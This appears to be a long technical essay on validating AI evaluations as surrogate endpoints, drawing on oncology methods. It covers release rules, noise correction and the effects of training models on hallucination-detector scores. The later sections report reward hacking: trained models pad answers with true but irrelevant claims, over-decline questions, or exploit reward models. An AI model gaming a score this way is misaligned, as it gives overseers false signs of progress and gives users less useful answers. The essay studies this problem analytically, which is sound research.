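Successful surrogates tend to involve the return of cancer after treatment of early disease. For example, The ASCO Post's *meta analysis of intermediate clinical endpoints as surrogates for overall survival* reports that survival without metastasis was the only common surrogate that tracked overall survival well in prostate cancer that had not spread.

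Researchers do not always apply the test or accept its result. *Progression-free survival as a surrogate for overall survival in oncology trials* (Belin, Tan and colleagues, 2020) examined 91 studies of that surrogate. Of the 47 that concluded it was valid, 24 reported a trial-level R² of at least 0.6, and 15 gave no supporting figures. Some of the 91 studies correlated the average outcomes of whole arms instead of treatment effects. An arm with healthier patients will do better on both endpoints, so this correlation can be strong even if treatment effects on one endpoint don't predict effects on the other.

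There is no agreed threshold for accepting a surrogate. Belin and colleagues used an R² of 0.6. Germany's institute for assessing medical treatments is stricter. According to *Uncertain magnitude of benefit of early second-generation androgen receptor antagonist treatment*, it calls a surrogate reliable only if the lower confidence limit for the correlation (the square root of R²) is at least 0.85, and invalid if the upper limit is 0.70 or less. Even disease-free survival in HER2-positive breast cancer would be neither reliable nor invalid by this standard, since its lower limit of 0.67 for R² corresponds to a correlation of 0.82.

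Some of the poor results may understate the relation, though. Belin and colleagues note that most researchers use a simple regression that ignores the error in each trial's estimated effects, and this error makes a relation look weaker than it is.

### Applying the test to language models

Schultzberg, who works at Spotify, applies the whole method to AI products, with each product change taking the place of a trial. The surrogate is an automated evaluation, often a language model judge, and the true endpoint is something users do. In the running example of a customer support assistant, the surrogate is the judge's verdict on whether a reply solves the problem, and the true endpoint is whether the customer goes seven days without further help.

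Schultzberg distinguishes four things that people mean when they call an evaluation valid. For a hallucination detector they would be:

| Level | What the developer compares | What a good result shows |
|---|---|---|
| Single output | Verdicts and reference labels on the same claims | The detector often recognises a false claim |
| System | Average scores and average truthfulness of different models | The detector ranks very different models correctly |
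| One experiment | Score, label and arm for each answer | The score accounts for this intervention's effect |
| Many interventions | Effects on the score and effects on truthfulness | The score can predict the effect of a similar intervention |

Most validation of language model evaluations covers only the first two rows, but deciding whether to release a change without checking its real effect depends on the last row.

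Schultzberg proves that the conditions in the third and last rows can each hold without the other, so checking one does not replace checking the other. In one construction, every intervention raises the score by 1 or 2 points. Within each intervention, the outcome depends on the arm only through the score, so Prentice's criterion holds exactly. But the relation between score and outcome varies across interventions so that the effect on the outcome is equally likely to be +1 or −1 whether the score rose by 1 or 2 points, and the size of the rise therefore doesn't help a developer predict the direction of the effect.

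This construction is hard to reproduce with a yes-or-no detector. If Prentice's criterion held, truthfulness could fall as the pass rate rose only if passing claims were true less often than flagged ones, so the detector would have to be worse than chance in half of the interventions. If the detector were always better than chance, truthfulness would change in the same direction as the pass rate, though the size of the effect could vary a great deal.

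In the other half of the proof, the effects on the score and on the outcome are identical in every intervention, but each answer's score contains noise. Even when an answer's score is known, the arm therefore still gives information about how good the answer is, so Prentice's criterion fails every time. An imperfect detector that is equally accurate in all arms fails for the same reason. Developers might reject it after one experiment, even though the effects on its score are an exact multiple of the true effects and its trial-level R² is 1.

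### How noise hides a relation

Each point in a plot of past interventions is an estimate of an intervention's true effects from a limited number of prompts and users, so random error spreads the points out.

Suppose the true effects on the score have a standard deviation of 2 points across interventions, and each estimate has a standard error of 1 point. The variance of the true effects is 4, and the variance of the estimates is 4 + 1 = 5, so 80% of the variation is real. Suppose also that the true effects on the outcome have a standard deviation of 0.3 points, and the standard error is 0.3 as well. Then only 50% of the variation in those estimates is real. If the true R² is 0.6, the observed one will tend towards

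0.8 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.24

A team could easily discard a useful evaluation on the strength of that number.

To correct it, Schultzberg subtracts the average squared standard error of the team's past estimates from their observed variance, once for the score and once for the outcome. Here that brings the score variance from 5 back to 4 and the outcome variance from 0.18 back to 0.09. The covariance needs no correction if errors in the two estimates are unrelated, which is plausible when the evaluation and the user experiment share no data.

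In simulations with 200 interventions, a true R² of 0.5 and noise as large as the real variation, the uncorrected estimate averaged 0.13 and the corrected one 0.53. The correction removed most of the bias, but a single corrected estimate was still typically off by about 0.17.

### A rule for releasing a change

With the corrected figures, a team can calculate the probability that a new change is harmful, given how much its score moved. Schultzberg's rule then has three outcomes:

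- release the change if the probability that it fails to improve the outcome is at most α, a risk the team has chosen
- reject it if the probability that it improves the outcome is at most α
- otherwise, run an experiment that measures the outcome

The simplest version assumes that the effects on score and outcome follow a joint normal distribution. In the running example, the average change raises the score by 0.5 points and the outcome by 0.05 points. The other numbers are those of the noise example, and a new change's score also has a standard error of 1 point. The prediction is then

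expected effect on the outcome = 0.05 + 0.093 × (observed change in score − 0.5)

with a standard deviation of 0.22 points around it. For a 10% risk, the expected effect must be at least 1.28 standard deviations above zero, or 0.28 points. This requires the score to rise by 2.94 points, which is the surrogate threshold effect for this rule. A change whose score falls by 3.02 points or more is rejected.

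With these numbers, 14% of changes can be released and 6% rejected without an experiment. The other 80% still need one, even though an R² of 0.6 would meet Belin and colleagues' criterion. The threshold falls to 1.85 points with an R² of 0.9 and rises to 4.84 with an R² of 0.3. It also rises when the evaluation of the new change is noisier, reaching 5.18 points if the standard error is 2 points instead of 1.

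A real team has to estimate all these quantities from its own history. Schultzberg simulated teams that aimed for a 5% risk of a release failing to help. On average, 3.3% of releases failed to help for teams with 100 past interventions, and 2.7% for teams with 400. But 20% of the teams with 100 interventions exceeded the 5% limit, as did 6% of those with 400. In the worst case, almost 17% of releases failed to help.

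The rule is less reliable when the history contains an unnoticed mix of different kinds of change. In another simulation, one intervention in five came from a hidden group in which the score predicted truthfulness much less well. The estimated R² was about right, at 0.34 against a true 0.33, but 26% of releases failed to help, although the rule was supposed to limit such failures to 10%. This can happen because R² describes the whole collection, while the changes with the highest scores may come disproportionately from the group where the score is least predictive.

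### How pooling creates a relation

Combining different kinds of intervention can also produce a high R² when changes in score and truthfulness are unrelated within each kind. Suppose a developer has tried many prompt edits that shorten the instructions and many upgrades to a larger model. The edits lower both score and truthfulness by 3 points on average, and the upgrades raise both by 3. Within each kind, the two effects vary independently with a variance of 1, so the score doesn't help the developer tell a good edit from a bad one, or a good upgrade from a bad one.

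When the developer pools equal numbers of the two, the distance between the groups adds 9 to each variance and 9 to the covariance:

R² = 9² / (10 × 10) = 0.81

This would pass most published cut-offs, but it shows only that upgrades beat prompt edits. Schultzberg regards the common practice of validating a benchmark across very different models as the extreme case. The benchmark looks excellent because the models differ so much in ability, and developers then use it to judge small changes to one model.

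In a less extreme simulation, the R² between score changes and truth changes was 0.72 for one class of changes, 0.02 for another, and 0.27 when the classes were pooled. A team that applied the pooled rule to the weaker class, aiming for a 5% risk, would have released about one change in ten, and 10.6% of those releases would have failed to help. Under a rule fitted to the weaker class alone, the team would have needed a score rise of 13.5 points to release a change without an experiment, and would have had to test every change.

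Schultzberg therefore wants teams to define their classes before they estimate anything. They can then check whether the line has the same slope in each class, and whether it predicts the change in truthfulness for interventions they left out of the fit. Neither check would reveal a group that nobody thought to separate.

### The chance of a paradox in the next trial

A developer may want to know how likely the next intervention is to raise the score but lower truthfulness. Michael Elliott and colleagues worked out such probabilities for medicine in 2015. *Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk* (Shafie Khorassani, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) restates their method, which assumes that effects on the surrogate and the true endpoint follow a joint normal distribution across trials. It then calculates the probability that the surrogate improves while the true endpoint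 worsens.

In Schultzberg's running example, this gives about 12% for a new change whose score is not yet known. Even with an R² of 0.6, about 21% of the changes that truly raise the score harm the outcome.

The risk depends on the average effects as well as the correlation. A paradox is unlikely when nearly every intervention in a class helps by a wide margin, even if the score is a poor predictor. But if the average benefit is close to zero, as it often is for small product changes, the risk can be considerable despite a strong correlation. Elliott and colleagues also calculate how large an observed effect on the surrogate must be to keep the probability of harm below a chosen level. Schultzberg's release threshold is based on the same formula.

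Shafie Khorassani and colleagues let the risk vary with patients' characteristics. A similar model for detectors could show that an intervention is safe on history questions but risky on medical ones, although each extra characteristic would require data from more past interventions.

The normal distribution is convenient, but the relation between surrogate and outcome may be curved, and its shape may change between trials. *A Functional-Class Meta-Analytic Framework for Quantifying Surrogate Resilience* (Hsiao and Parast, 2026) extends the resilience probability to this setting. Researchers with only one past study had to guess how far the curves relating truth to score might drift, but with several studies they can estimate the drift from how much individual studies deviate from an average curve for each arm. The rest of the method is much the same as in the single-study version.

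In Hsiao and Parast's simulations with 10 past studies of 100 people per arm, their method's estimates were close to the true values on average. When the true probability of harm was 77%, their method gave 76% and the older method of Elliott and colleagues gave 37%. When it was 8%, their method gave 8% and the older one gave 38%. Hsiao and Parast stress that their simulations violated the older method's assumptions, so the comparison is only an illustration.

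Hsiao and Parast's real example is less persuasive. They treated psychiatrists in the schizophrenia trials as separate studies and held two back. The estimated risk of the paradox was 15% for a psychiatrist whose patients showed it and 2% for one whose patients improved on both measures. The standard errors were 35 and 31 percentage points, so the data are consistent with no difference, although Hsiao and Parast take the estimates as evidence that the method can distinguish such cases.

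Like Schultzberg's rule, these methods assume that the next intervention comes from the same population as the past ones. A drug that works in a new way, or a new training method, may violate this assumption.

### A test on headlines

Schultzberg tried the full procedure on public data from Upworthy, a website that ran thousands of experiments in which it showed readers different headlines for the same article. After exclusions, 183 experiments remained, each comparing two headlines. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, rated how clearly each headline told readers what they would get, scoring it five times on a scale from 0 to 100. The true endpoint was the share of readers who clicked.

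The corrected R² was 0.023. Noise doesn't explain the low value, since the measurements were precise enough to preserve about 68% of the real R². With a permitted risk of 10%, the rule required a headline's rating to rise by 134 points for approval, which is more than the scale allows, so it sent all 183 headlines to an experiment. Schultzberg also divided the headlines into 10 classes, but each had only 9 to 27 experiments, and the data didn't establish a relation in any of them.

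The outcome was clicks, and the judge rated headlines for clarity. A headline that withholds the point may attract more clicks than one that gives it away, so a weak relation between clarity and clicks is unsurprising. Neither measures truthfulness, so the result has no bearing on how well hallucination detectors predict it. The result does show that the procedure does not approve changes when the score is uninformative, which is what a developer would want.

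Schultzberg also cites work on customer support assistants that compares changes in a judge's scores with changes in business results. This comparison is closer to ordinary practice, but customers can be satisfied with a false answer.

### What a corpus for detectors would need

To test a hallucination detector in this way, researchers would need a corpus of past interventions, each with an effect on the score and an effect on truthfulness. The corpus would measure how much the detector's bias varies. With the control arm's error rates from the earlier worked example, the formula for a reversed sign gives

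effect on score = 0.7 × effect on truthfulness + b

where b is again the bias from a change in the detector's accuracy. Across many interventions, its average shifts the line, and the regression can allow for that. Only its variation from one intervention to the next makes the score a poor predictor. If b varies independently of the effect on truthfulness, then

R² = 0.49 × variance of the true effects / (0.49 × variance of the true effects + variance of b)

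When the standard deviation of the true effects is 3 points, R² is 0.95 if the standard deviation of b is 0.5 points, 0.52 if it is 2, and 0.22 if it is 4.

The detector has to use the same judge model, instructions, threshold and source of evidence for every intervention, because a new judge or source of evidence can change the scores by itself, as Amatya and colleagues found. Live web search makes this difficult because the pages it returns change from month to month. If the detector's accuracy drifts in ways unrelated to the interventions, Schultzberg shows that the measured R² will be too low, and collecting more prompts will not correct it.

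All the interventions should belong to one class, such as changes to retrieval, that the researchers define in advance. The corpus also has to include interventions that lowered the score. Developers tend to drop those early, which narrows the range of scores, and Schultzberg shows that this can make the detector look stronger than it is. After such filtering, the noise correction may subtract more variation than is left, so an R² that should be 0.6 can come out as 1.

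Both arms of every intervention need reference labels, as in a single experiment. If people label the same answers that the detector scored, an arm that happens to draw easy questions will do well on both measures, so the errors in the estimated effects on score and truthfulness will be correlated. Across a corpus of interventions, these correlated errors can inflate the estimated R². In Schultzberg's simulations, an error correlation of 0.3 raised it from 0.60 to 0.86, and a correlation of 0.5 raised it to 0.98. Researchers can use one set of prompts for the scores and another for the labels, or fit a model that estimates the correlation, as the full method of Molenberghs and colleagues does.

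Schultzberg's simulations start at 100 interventions, where one team in five exceeded its risk limit, so 200 would be a more comfortable target. Suppose about 80% of claims are true and the real effects have a standard deviation of 3 percentage points. For the noise to be no larger than the real variation, each intervention needs about 360 independent labelled claims in its treatment arm and as many in its control arm. That is about 71,000 labels for 100 interventions and 142,000 for 200. Comparing answers to the same prompts would reduce the number, and errors that cluster within answers would increase it. Reusing one labelled control arm for every intervention would nearly halve the number of labels, but chance error in the control sample would then shift all the estimates together, and Schultzberg's method assumes that they are independent.

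The audit of VeriScore by Amatya and colleagues had some of these elements on a small scale. It had 50 labels per system, so a difference in truthfulness between two systems has a standard error of about 10 percentage points. Even with perfect labels, its five training methods would be too few to fit a reliable line.

A large AI company that already labels its experiments could build such a corpus at little extra cost. For a developer starting without labels, the return is uncertain. In Schultzberg's example, the rule settled one change in five without an experiment. At that rate, a developer who paid to label 100 interventions would have to evaluate about 500 more before the detector saved as many labels as went into the corpus.

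## What happens when a model is trained on the detector's score

Past interventions can guide a developer only if the next one resembles them, and training a model on the detector's score is unlike most interventions. A new prompt or a larger document collection may happen to change the detector's accuracy, but developers don't choose it for that effect. Training on the score reinforces whatever raises the score, including changes that make the detector less accurate.

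In the earlier formula, a change in the score combines a change in truthfulness with the bias b. Training raises the sum, so if b is easier to raise than truthfulness, most of the gain will come from b. A drug company would run a similar risk if it screened a million compounds and kept the one that suppressed the most extra heartbeats. That compound might have ranked first because of an unusual effect that none of the older drugs had.

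### How optimisation changes the relation

Most developers who train on a score use reinforcement learning. The model writes several answers to a prompt, a program gives each one a number called the reward, and training makes the answers with above-average rewards more likely. Developers usually add a penalty for moving too far from the original model. Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, write the quantity that training maximises as

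average reward − β × distance from the original model

The distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much the probabilities of the model's answers have changed, and β sets the strength of the penalty. If training reaches the best possible solution, the new probability of each answer is proportional to

old probability × e^(reward / β)

A small β therefore favours the answers with the highest rewards, even if the original model hardly ever gave them.

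Suppose 60% of a model's answers are careless, and half of their claims are true. Another 39% are careful, and 70% of their claims are true. All the true claims in these two groups are relevant. The last 1% drift into general facts about another subject, and 90% of their claims are true but none are relevant. All answers have the same number of claims, and the detector never mistakes a false claim for a true one. The reward is the share of an answer's claims that the detector marks as supported.

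| | Answers that drift off the subject | Average detector score | Claims that are true and relevant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1% | 58% | 57% |
| β = 0.2 | 4% | 64% | 60% |
| β = 0.1 | 14% | 70% | 58% |
| β = 0.05 | 58% | 81% | 29% |

Mild training on the detector's score helps because it replaces careless answers with careful ones. Stronger training mostly replaces both kinds with off-topic answers. A developer who labelled 200 answers before training would expect to find only two off-topic ones, and would correctly conclude that the score tracked quality well in the original model.

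Researchers met this problem before they began to train on hallucination detectors. Chat models often learn from a reward model that predicts which of two answers people would prefer. In 2022 Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton used one large reward model in place of human judgement, trained other reward models to imitate it, and optimised answers against the imitations. The imitations' scores kept rising, but the large model's scores rose at first and then fell, much like the last column of the table. Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) explain in *Features as Rewards* that a flexible reward model can fit a limited set of labels in many ways, some of which fail on the new kinds of answer that training produces.

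*Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) argues that reward hacking depends more on the course of training than on a reward that leaves out part of what people want. When models exploited shortcuts, their weight updates turned sharply away from the directions seen in clean training. The paper proposes restricting updates to trusted directions. This work concerns reasoning tasks, and someone still has to decide which training runs were clean.

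### True claims that do not answer the question

Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, trained Llama 3.1 8B to reason before giving long factual answers. Their reward uses the claim checker VeriScore. If VeriScore finds T claims in an answer and supports F of them, then

reward = F / (T + 1) + λ × log(1 + F) + μ × W

The first term is close to factual precision, and the second rewards detail. W is 1 if a judge model rates the answer above one from the original model, and 0 otherwise. This last term is meant to keep answers relevant and helpful. The weights λ and μ set how much detail and relevance count. An answer in the wrong format gets −1.

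Chen, Kulikov and colleagues divide the number of supported claims by the total number of claims plus 1. They added the 1 to avoid dividing by zero, but Amatya and colleagues point out that it also rewards longer answers of the same precision. Without it, a model could earn a perfect score by stating a single true fact. With it, one supported claim out of one earns 0.5, while 30 out of 30 earn 0.97.

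A model can also raise its reward by giving correct facts that don't answer the question, which Chen, Kulikov and colleagues saw in early experiments. When asked who Leon Wildes was, a model replied that he was an immigration attorney, said that details of his work were not readily available, and offered to explain immigration law instead. It then gave a long list of correct facts about immigration law. VeriScore rated the answer highly for both precision and detail.

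The researchers then trained models using different parts of the reward. The figures below are averages over six sets of prompts. The win rate is how often a judge model chose the trained model's answer over the original model's, so 50% means no change.

| Reward | Precision | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
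| Precision | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail (λ = 0.01) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three (λ = 0.01) | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
| All three (λ = 0.1) | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

A developer who looked only at VeriScore would have chosen the model trained on precision and detail, which has the highest precision and the lowest win rate. The researchers read its answers and found general statements that were correct but had little to do with the question. The relevance term largely fixed this, but a heavy weight on detail brought the problem back.

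Across the five trained models, the correlation between precision and win rate is −0.82. Five models are too few to estimate trial-level surrogacy, and win rate measures general quality rather than truth. All five made fewer unsupported claims than the original model, as measured by VeriScore. Every reward in the table may have worked if the true endpoint is the share of claims that are false, but precision is a poor guide to which worked best if the endpoint is the number of correct and relevant facts the user receives.

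The training method can make a similar difference. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues also tried direct preference optimisation, in which a model learns from a fixed set of paired answers, one better and one worse. They chose pairs with a large gap in precision, and kept the lengths nearly equal so that the model would not just learn to be brief. The resulting model and the best reinforcement learning model had almost the same precision (67.8% and 68.1%), but their win rates were 37.8% and 54.4%.

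Models, not people, judged all these outcomes. The researchers used different judges for training and for the final test. The reward came from a version of VeriScore that ran on Llama 3.3 70B, and the final scores came from the original version, which has its own specially trained models. The untrained Llama 8B judged relevance during training, while GPT-4o decided the win rates. These precautions make it less likely that the gains come from the quirks of one judge, but they do not remove weaknesses that both versions of VeriScore share, such as giving credit for irrelevant claims. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues cite the cost of human checking, about $4 an answer. At that price, checking 200 answers from each of two models would have cost $1,600.

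Amatya and colleagues, who call this method FactGRPO, trained their own version and found the same incentive. Asked for a biography of a garden designer named Diego Suarez, one model wrote that it had no information about such a person and then described what garden designers do. This answer scored 0.93 on the precision term alone. The run did not include the relevance term, which adds at most 0.1 at its usual weight. The untrained model's biographies had an average precision of 35%, so a typical biography would have scored about half as much as this answer, even with the full relevance bonus.

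It is less clear that training made irrelevant claims more common. The model trained with the full reward included true but irrelevant claims in 36% of its biographies, the lowest share among the models that wrote long answers; the highest was 46%. Removing irrelevant claims lowered its precision less than the untrained model's on biographies, but slightly more on general requests. Amatya and colleagues showed that irrelevant claims raise the reward, but the model had hardly begun to exploit this in their short training run.

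### Five training methods on one base model

Amatya and colleagues applied five methods to Llama 3.1 8B: FactGRPO, FLAME, FactAlign, KnowRL and FAITH. FLAME trains the model to prefer its answers that have higher factual precision. FactAlign uses a claim checker to mark whole answers and single sentences as desirable or undesirable. KnowRL and FAITH were designed for short questions with known answers. KnowRL gives credit for declining to answer, while FAITH estimates whether the model knows the answer to each prompt and adjusts the reward based on that estimate.

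The short questions in the table come from SimpleQA, a collection of 1,000 in this test that small models usually get wrong.

| Model | Supported claims per biography | Precision on biographies | Short questions declined | Correct, of those attempted | Correct, of all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 12.0 | 35.1% | 81.2% | 18.1% | 3.4% |
| FLAME | 10.6 | 33.8% | 85.1% | 21.5% | 3.2% |
| FactAlign | 11.7 | 34.3% | 81.3% | 17.1% | 3.2% |
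| KnowRL | 11.3 | 28.1% | 82.2% | 18.0% | 3.2% |
| FactGRPO | 10.1 | 34.2% | 41.4% | 8.9% | 5.2% |
| FAITH | 0.4 | 37.4% | 0% | 4.9% | 4.9% |

None of the methods made the model substantially more factual. With irrelevant claims removed, FactGRPO had a statistically significant gain of 0.017 in F1@K on biographies, but the gain was no longer significant when the researchers recalculated K with one more model in the pool. On TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, FactGRPO lost about 18 points of accuracy and FAITH lost about 25.

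FAITH has the highest precision on biographies because it writes very short ones. The average one is three words long, down from 274, and contains less than half a supported claim. The shortening probably comes from an earlier training stage rather than the reward. In that stage, before reinforcement learning, the model learned to imitate short answers from question-answering collections, and its biographies were already three words long by the end of it.

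On short questions, FLAME cut wrong answers from 154 to 117, which may be a worthwhile benefit, but it did not answer more questions correctly. It attempted 149 questions instead of 188 and got 32 right instead of 34, so its accuracy on attempted questions rose from 18.1% to 21.5%. FactGRPO, by contrast, declined far less often, and its wrong answers rose from 154 to 534. Again, the earlier imitation stage had already produced nearly the same figures.

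KnowRL's published model is a more extreme case. On a set of 500 short questions, its accuracy on the ones it answered rose from 2.0% to 5.7%, roughly as its developers had reported. But the share of questions it declined rose from 10% to 93%, and its correct answers fell from nine to two.

This result is what one would expect from KnowRL's main reward, which gives 2 points for a correct answer, 1 for declining and −1 for a wrong answer. If p is the probability of being right, an attempt earns on average

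2p − (1 − p) = 3p − 1

which exceeds 1 only if p is above two thirds. On questions this hard, a model that maximised the reward would decline almost every time. Four of Amatya and colleagues' training runs did end with the model declining at least 97% of questions. In a fifth, which used the published settings and began with a stage of imitation, the model declined only 0.2%. An incentive can be present in the reward without the model acting on it, and a small change in the training settings can decide whether it does.

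These results are weak evidence about what longer training would do. Amatya and colleagues ran FactGRPO for 400 steps, about a tenth of the original number, and trained a small set of added weights instead of the whole model. The average reward rose by only 0.014, from 0.704 to 0.718, so the run can hardly show what happens when a model maximises the score. They ran each method once, so the variation between runs is unknown. They also scored the long answers with VeriScore, which rejected many supported claims in their own human audit.

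Their tests of larger or published models were more favourable. FactAlign's published model made 12.0 unsupported claims per answer, down from 14.7 for its base model, and 32.4 supported claims, up from 30.5. When they rebuilt FLAME on a model with 70 billion parameters, it scored 2.6 points higher on biographies than a model with ordinary training. But a judge preferred its answers only 38% of the time, compared with the 51% that FLAME's developers had reported. Part of that gap may arise because the rebuilt version used substitutes for reward models that FLAME's developers never released.

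### Rewarding only answers without errors

Chen, Asai and colleagues tried to remove the incentive to pad answers with true but irrelevant claims. Their program retrieves passages related to the answer, and the model Qwen3-32B checks the whole answer against them. The reward is 1 if the model finds no contradiction and 0 if it finds any, so a claim that the passages neither support nor contradict does not lower the reward.

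Under this rule a model cannot make up for an error by adding true claims, because each added claim is another chance to contradict the passages. If every claim has an independent 10% chance of contradicting them, an answer with 10 claims earns the reward 35% of the time and an answer with 5 claims earns it 59% of the time. The best way to keep useful detail is to drop the least certain claims first. An answer with no claims always earns the reward, so training relies on the penalty for moving away from the original model to stop the model from saying nothing.

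The researchers trained two Qwen3 models and compared the new reward with one based on VeriScore. The results for the larger model, which has 8 billion parameters, are below. Lower is better in the first two rows, and higher is better in the others.

| Measure | Original model | VeriScore reward | All-or-nothing reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsupported claims in long answers | 61.9% | 40.6% | 37.5% |
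| Wrong answers to short questions | 60.6% | 42.3% | 27.6% |
| AlpacaEval (a judge's preference for the answers) | 54.7 | 42.2 | 53.9 |
| Average of ten tests of general ability | 61.6 | 59.6 | 62.2 |

On long answers, the two rewards had similar effects on the hallucination rate, but the VeriScore reward made the answers much less appealing to the judge. The model trained on it tended to make broad, safe statements. Chen, Asai and colleagues do not mention a relevance term when describing this reward, so this may not be a fair comparison with the full formula of Chen, Kulikov and colleagues.

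In biographies, the all-or-nothing reward cut the average number of claims from 30.0 to 13.6, while the number of correct claims only fell from 8.8 to 8.6, so the model seems to have removed mostly false claims. GPT-4.1 and a smaller version of it judged correctness by checking whether claims were supported, whereas the reward had only penalised contradictions. The final measure therefore used a different judge and a different rule from the reward, but it still relied on a model to check claims against retrieved text.

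The evidence from short questions is stronger because it rests on known answers. GPQA consists of multiple-choice science questions written by experts, and a program compares the chosen option with the key. After training, the model's wrong answers fell from 50% of these questions to 28%, and its correct answers fell from about 49% to 44%. It declined most of the rest. On PopQA, a set of questions about more and less famous subjects, wrong answers fell from 71% to 27% and correct ones from about 20% to 18%. When told to give its best guess every time, the model was slightly more accurate on both sets than before training. Training had not reduced its ability to answer, and had made it much better at declining questions it would have got wrong.

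Few people would object to losing 2 correct answers to avoid 44 wrong ones. This result is the best evidence so far that training on a detector's score can improve the true endpoint, because errors in the detector could not have produced the improvement on GPQA.

The method's results still depend on its settings. In one comparison, a penalty weight of 0.001 led to answers that were too short to be useful, while 0.003 prevented this. The researchers also stopped training if the score on any test of general ability fell by more than 10%. They then reported results on the same tests, so the finding that general ability held up is partly due to that rule.

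They also varied the reward to see which features mattered:

- Turning the VeriScore result into a yes-or-no reward, with a cut-off at 0.5, still made the answers less helpful.
- Penalising only contradicted claims, but counting them one by one, led the model to add true statements that were less relevant.
- Asking the verifier to rate the whole answer from 0 to 10 led the model to adopt styles that the verifier happened to favour.

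The method seems to require scoring the answer as a whole and giving no partial credit. Training on a judge's ratings of general quality worked worst of all, raising the rate of unsupported claims in long answers from 61.9% to 65.4%. Prasad and colleagues saw a similar result with an earlier version of their system, in which a model trained on another model's ratings of its corrections hallucinated more. They attributed this to the judge's poor ability to tell good corrections from bad ones.

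### Rewarding corrections with probes

Prasad and colleagues, at the AI company Goodfire, used activation probes instead of a judge or a web search. They worked with Gemma 3 12B, a Google model. Their system has four steps:

1. One probe finds the factual claims in an answer, and another estimates whether each is false.
2. When the second probe flags a claim, the model has to choose whether to keep, correct or withdraw it, and write a short continuation that does so.
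3. Two further probes estimate whether a correction or a withdrawal has dealt with the error.
4. Their estimates become the reward, provided that judge models find the text readable and specific.

The appeal of training on a detector's score is its low cost. Prasad and colleagues estimate that 300 training steps would have cost about $344,000 if Gemini 2.5 Pro with web search had supplied the reward, compared with about $3,800 with probes. They ran the probes on the original model's activations, which training does not change, to make the probes harder to exploit.

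The main result is a 58% reduction in hallucinations, but most of that reduction depends on using the probes while the model answers questions. The averages from three runs are as follows.

| Stage | Unsupported claims per answer | Contribution to the 58% |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 17.5 | |
| Trained model answering normally | 15.8 | 10 points |
| Trained model with its corrections inserted as it writes | 9.6 | 35 points |
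| After counting the errors it fixed or withdrew | 7.4 | 13 points |

A user would get the 10 points from the trained model alone. These look fairly safe from over-optimisation, since the reward applied to corrections, not the original claims, and the trained model made about as many claims per answer as before. The 35 points arise because a correction in the middle of an answer makes the rest of it more accurate. The last 13 points come from the corrections themselves, after subtracting the true claims that the model wrongly changed. In the last two rows, the model also wrote 32 versions of each correction, and the probes helped to choose the best.

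When Prasad and colleagues gave the untrained model the same monitoring and inserted a single version of each correction, hallucinations fell by about 31%. Training and choosing among 32 versions therefore account for a little under half of the 58% reduction.

The model also learned to withdraw claims, which is easier, before it learned to correct them. After 60 training steps, the share of detected errors that it properly withdrew had risen from 13% to 50%, while the share it fixed had fallen from 4% to 3%. Prasad and colleagues had included an adjustment that lowers the reward for withdrawals when they become too common, and by the end of training the model was fixing about 17% of detected errors.

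No such adjustment protected true claims. When the probe wrongly flagged one, the untrained model kept the claim 29% to 44% of the time, depending on the run, while the trained model almost never did, because keeping a claim always earned 0 and a readable, specific correction or withdrawal earned more than 0. About 85% of the probe's flags were correct, so this affected about one true claim per answer, and the 58% figure counts each as a new error. In about 3% of answers with inserted corrections, the problem spread through the answer. For example, when asked about the court case *Silverthorne Lumber Co. v. United States*, the model at one point wrote that it knew of no such case, then kept discussing the case and withdrawing what it had said.

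Gemini 2.5 Pro produced both the labels that trained the probes and the final grades, using the same instructions and search tools, so the grades were not independent of the labels. If Gemini tends to accept a certain kind of false correction, the probes will have learned to reward it, the model will have learned to write it, and Gemini will have graded it as a success. A grader that shares the detector's mistakes cannot reveal that a model has learned to satisfy the detector without becoming more accurate. Prasad and colleagues say they also checked labels by hand, but labels from people who had not seen Gemini's verdicts would be a stronger test.

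## Score changes from deleted claims, refusals and new model releases

Training on a detector's score can reward a model for exploiting the detector's mistakes. But the score can also rise when the detector makes no mistakes, because the system makes fewer claims or answers fewer questions. Factual precision does improve in that case, but the system may also leave out true claims it used to make.

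### The arithmetic of deletion and refusal

An answer with 14 true claims and 6 false ones has a precision of 0.70. If an editor cuts it to 5 claims, one of them false, precision rises to 0.80, even though the edit removes 10 true claims along with 5 false ones.

Two thirds of the deleted claims were true, and precision still went up. If the evidence supports S of an answer's T claims, and s of the d claims that the editor deletes, then

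(S − s) / (T − d) > S / T exactly when s / d < S / T

Precision rises whenever the share of true claims is lower among the deleted claims than in the whole answer (here, 0.67 compared with 0.70). A filter that is barely better than chance at spotting false claims will therefore raise precision, however many true claims it removes.

Some developers instead report the share of answers that contain at least one error. That share falls even if the editor deletes claims at random, because a shorter answer has fewer chances to contain an error, as with the all-or-nothing reward.

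Refusals have a similar effect. A model might answer 100 questions and get 60 right, then decline 50 of them after an update and get 42 of the other 50 right. Its accuracy on attempted questions rises from 60% to 84%, while users get 18 fewer correct answers and 32 fewer wrong ones.

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* gives a real example from SimpleQA, the set of short factual questions. The last three rows below follow from the first three.

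| Per 100 questions | o4-mini | gpt-5-thinking-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 24 | 22 |
| Wrong | 75 | 26 |
| Declined | 1 | 52 |
| Wrong, as a share of all questions | 75% | 26% |
| Wrong, as a share of attempted questions | 76% | 54% |
| Wrong, as a share of questions not answered correctly | 99% | 33% |

Each of the last three rows could reasonably be called a "hallucination rate". The newer model does better on all three but slightly worse on accuracy.

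### An experiment in repairing answers

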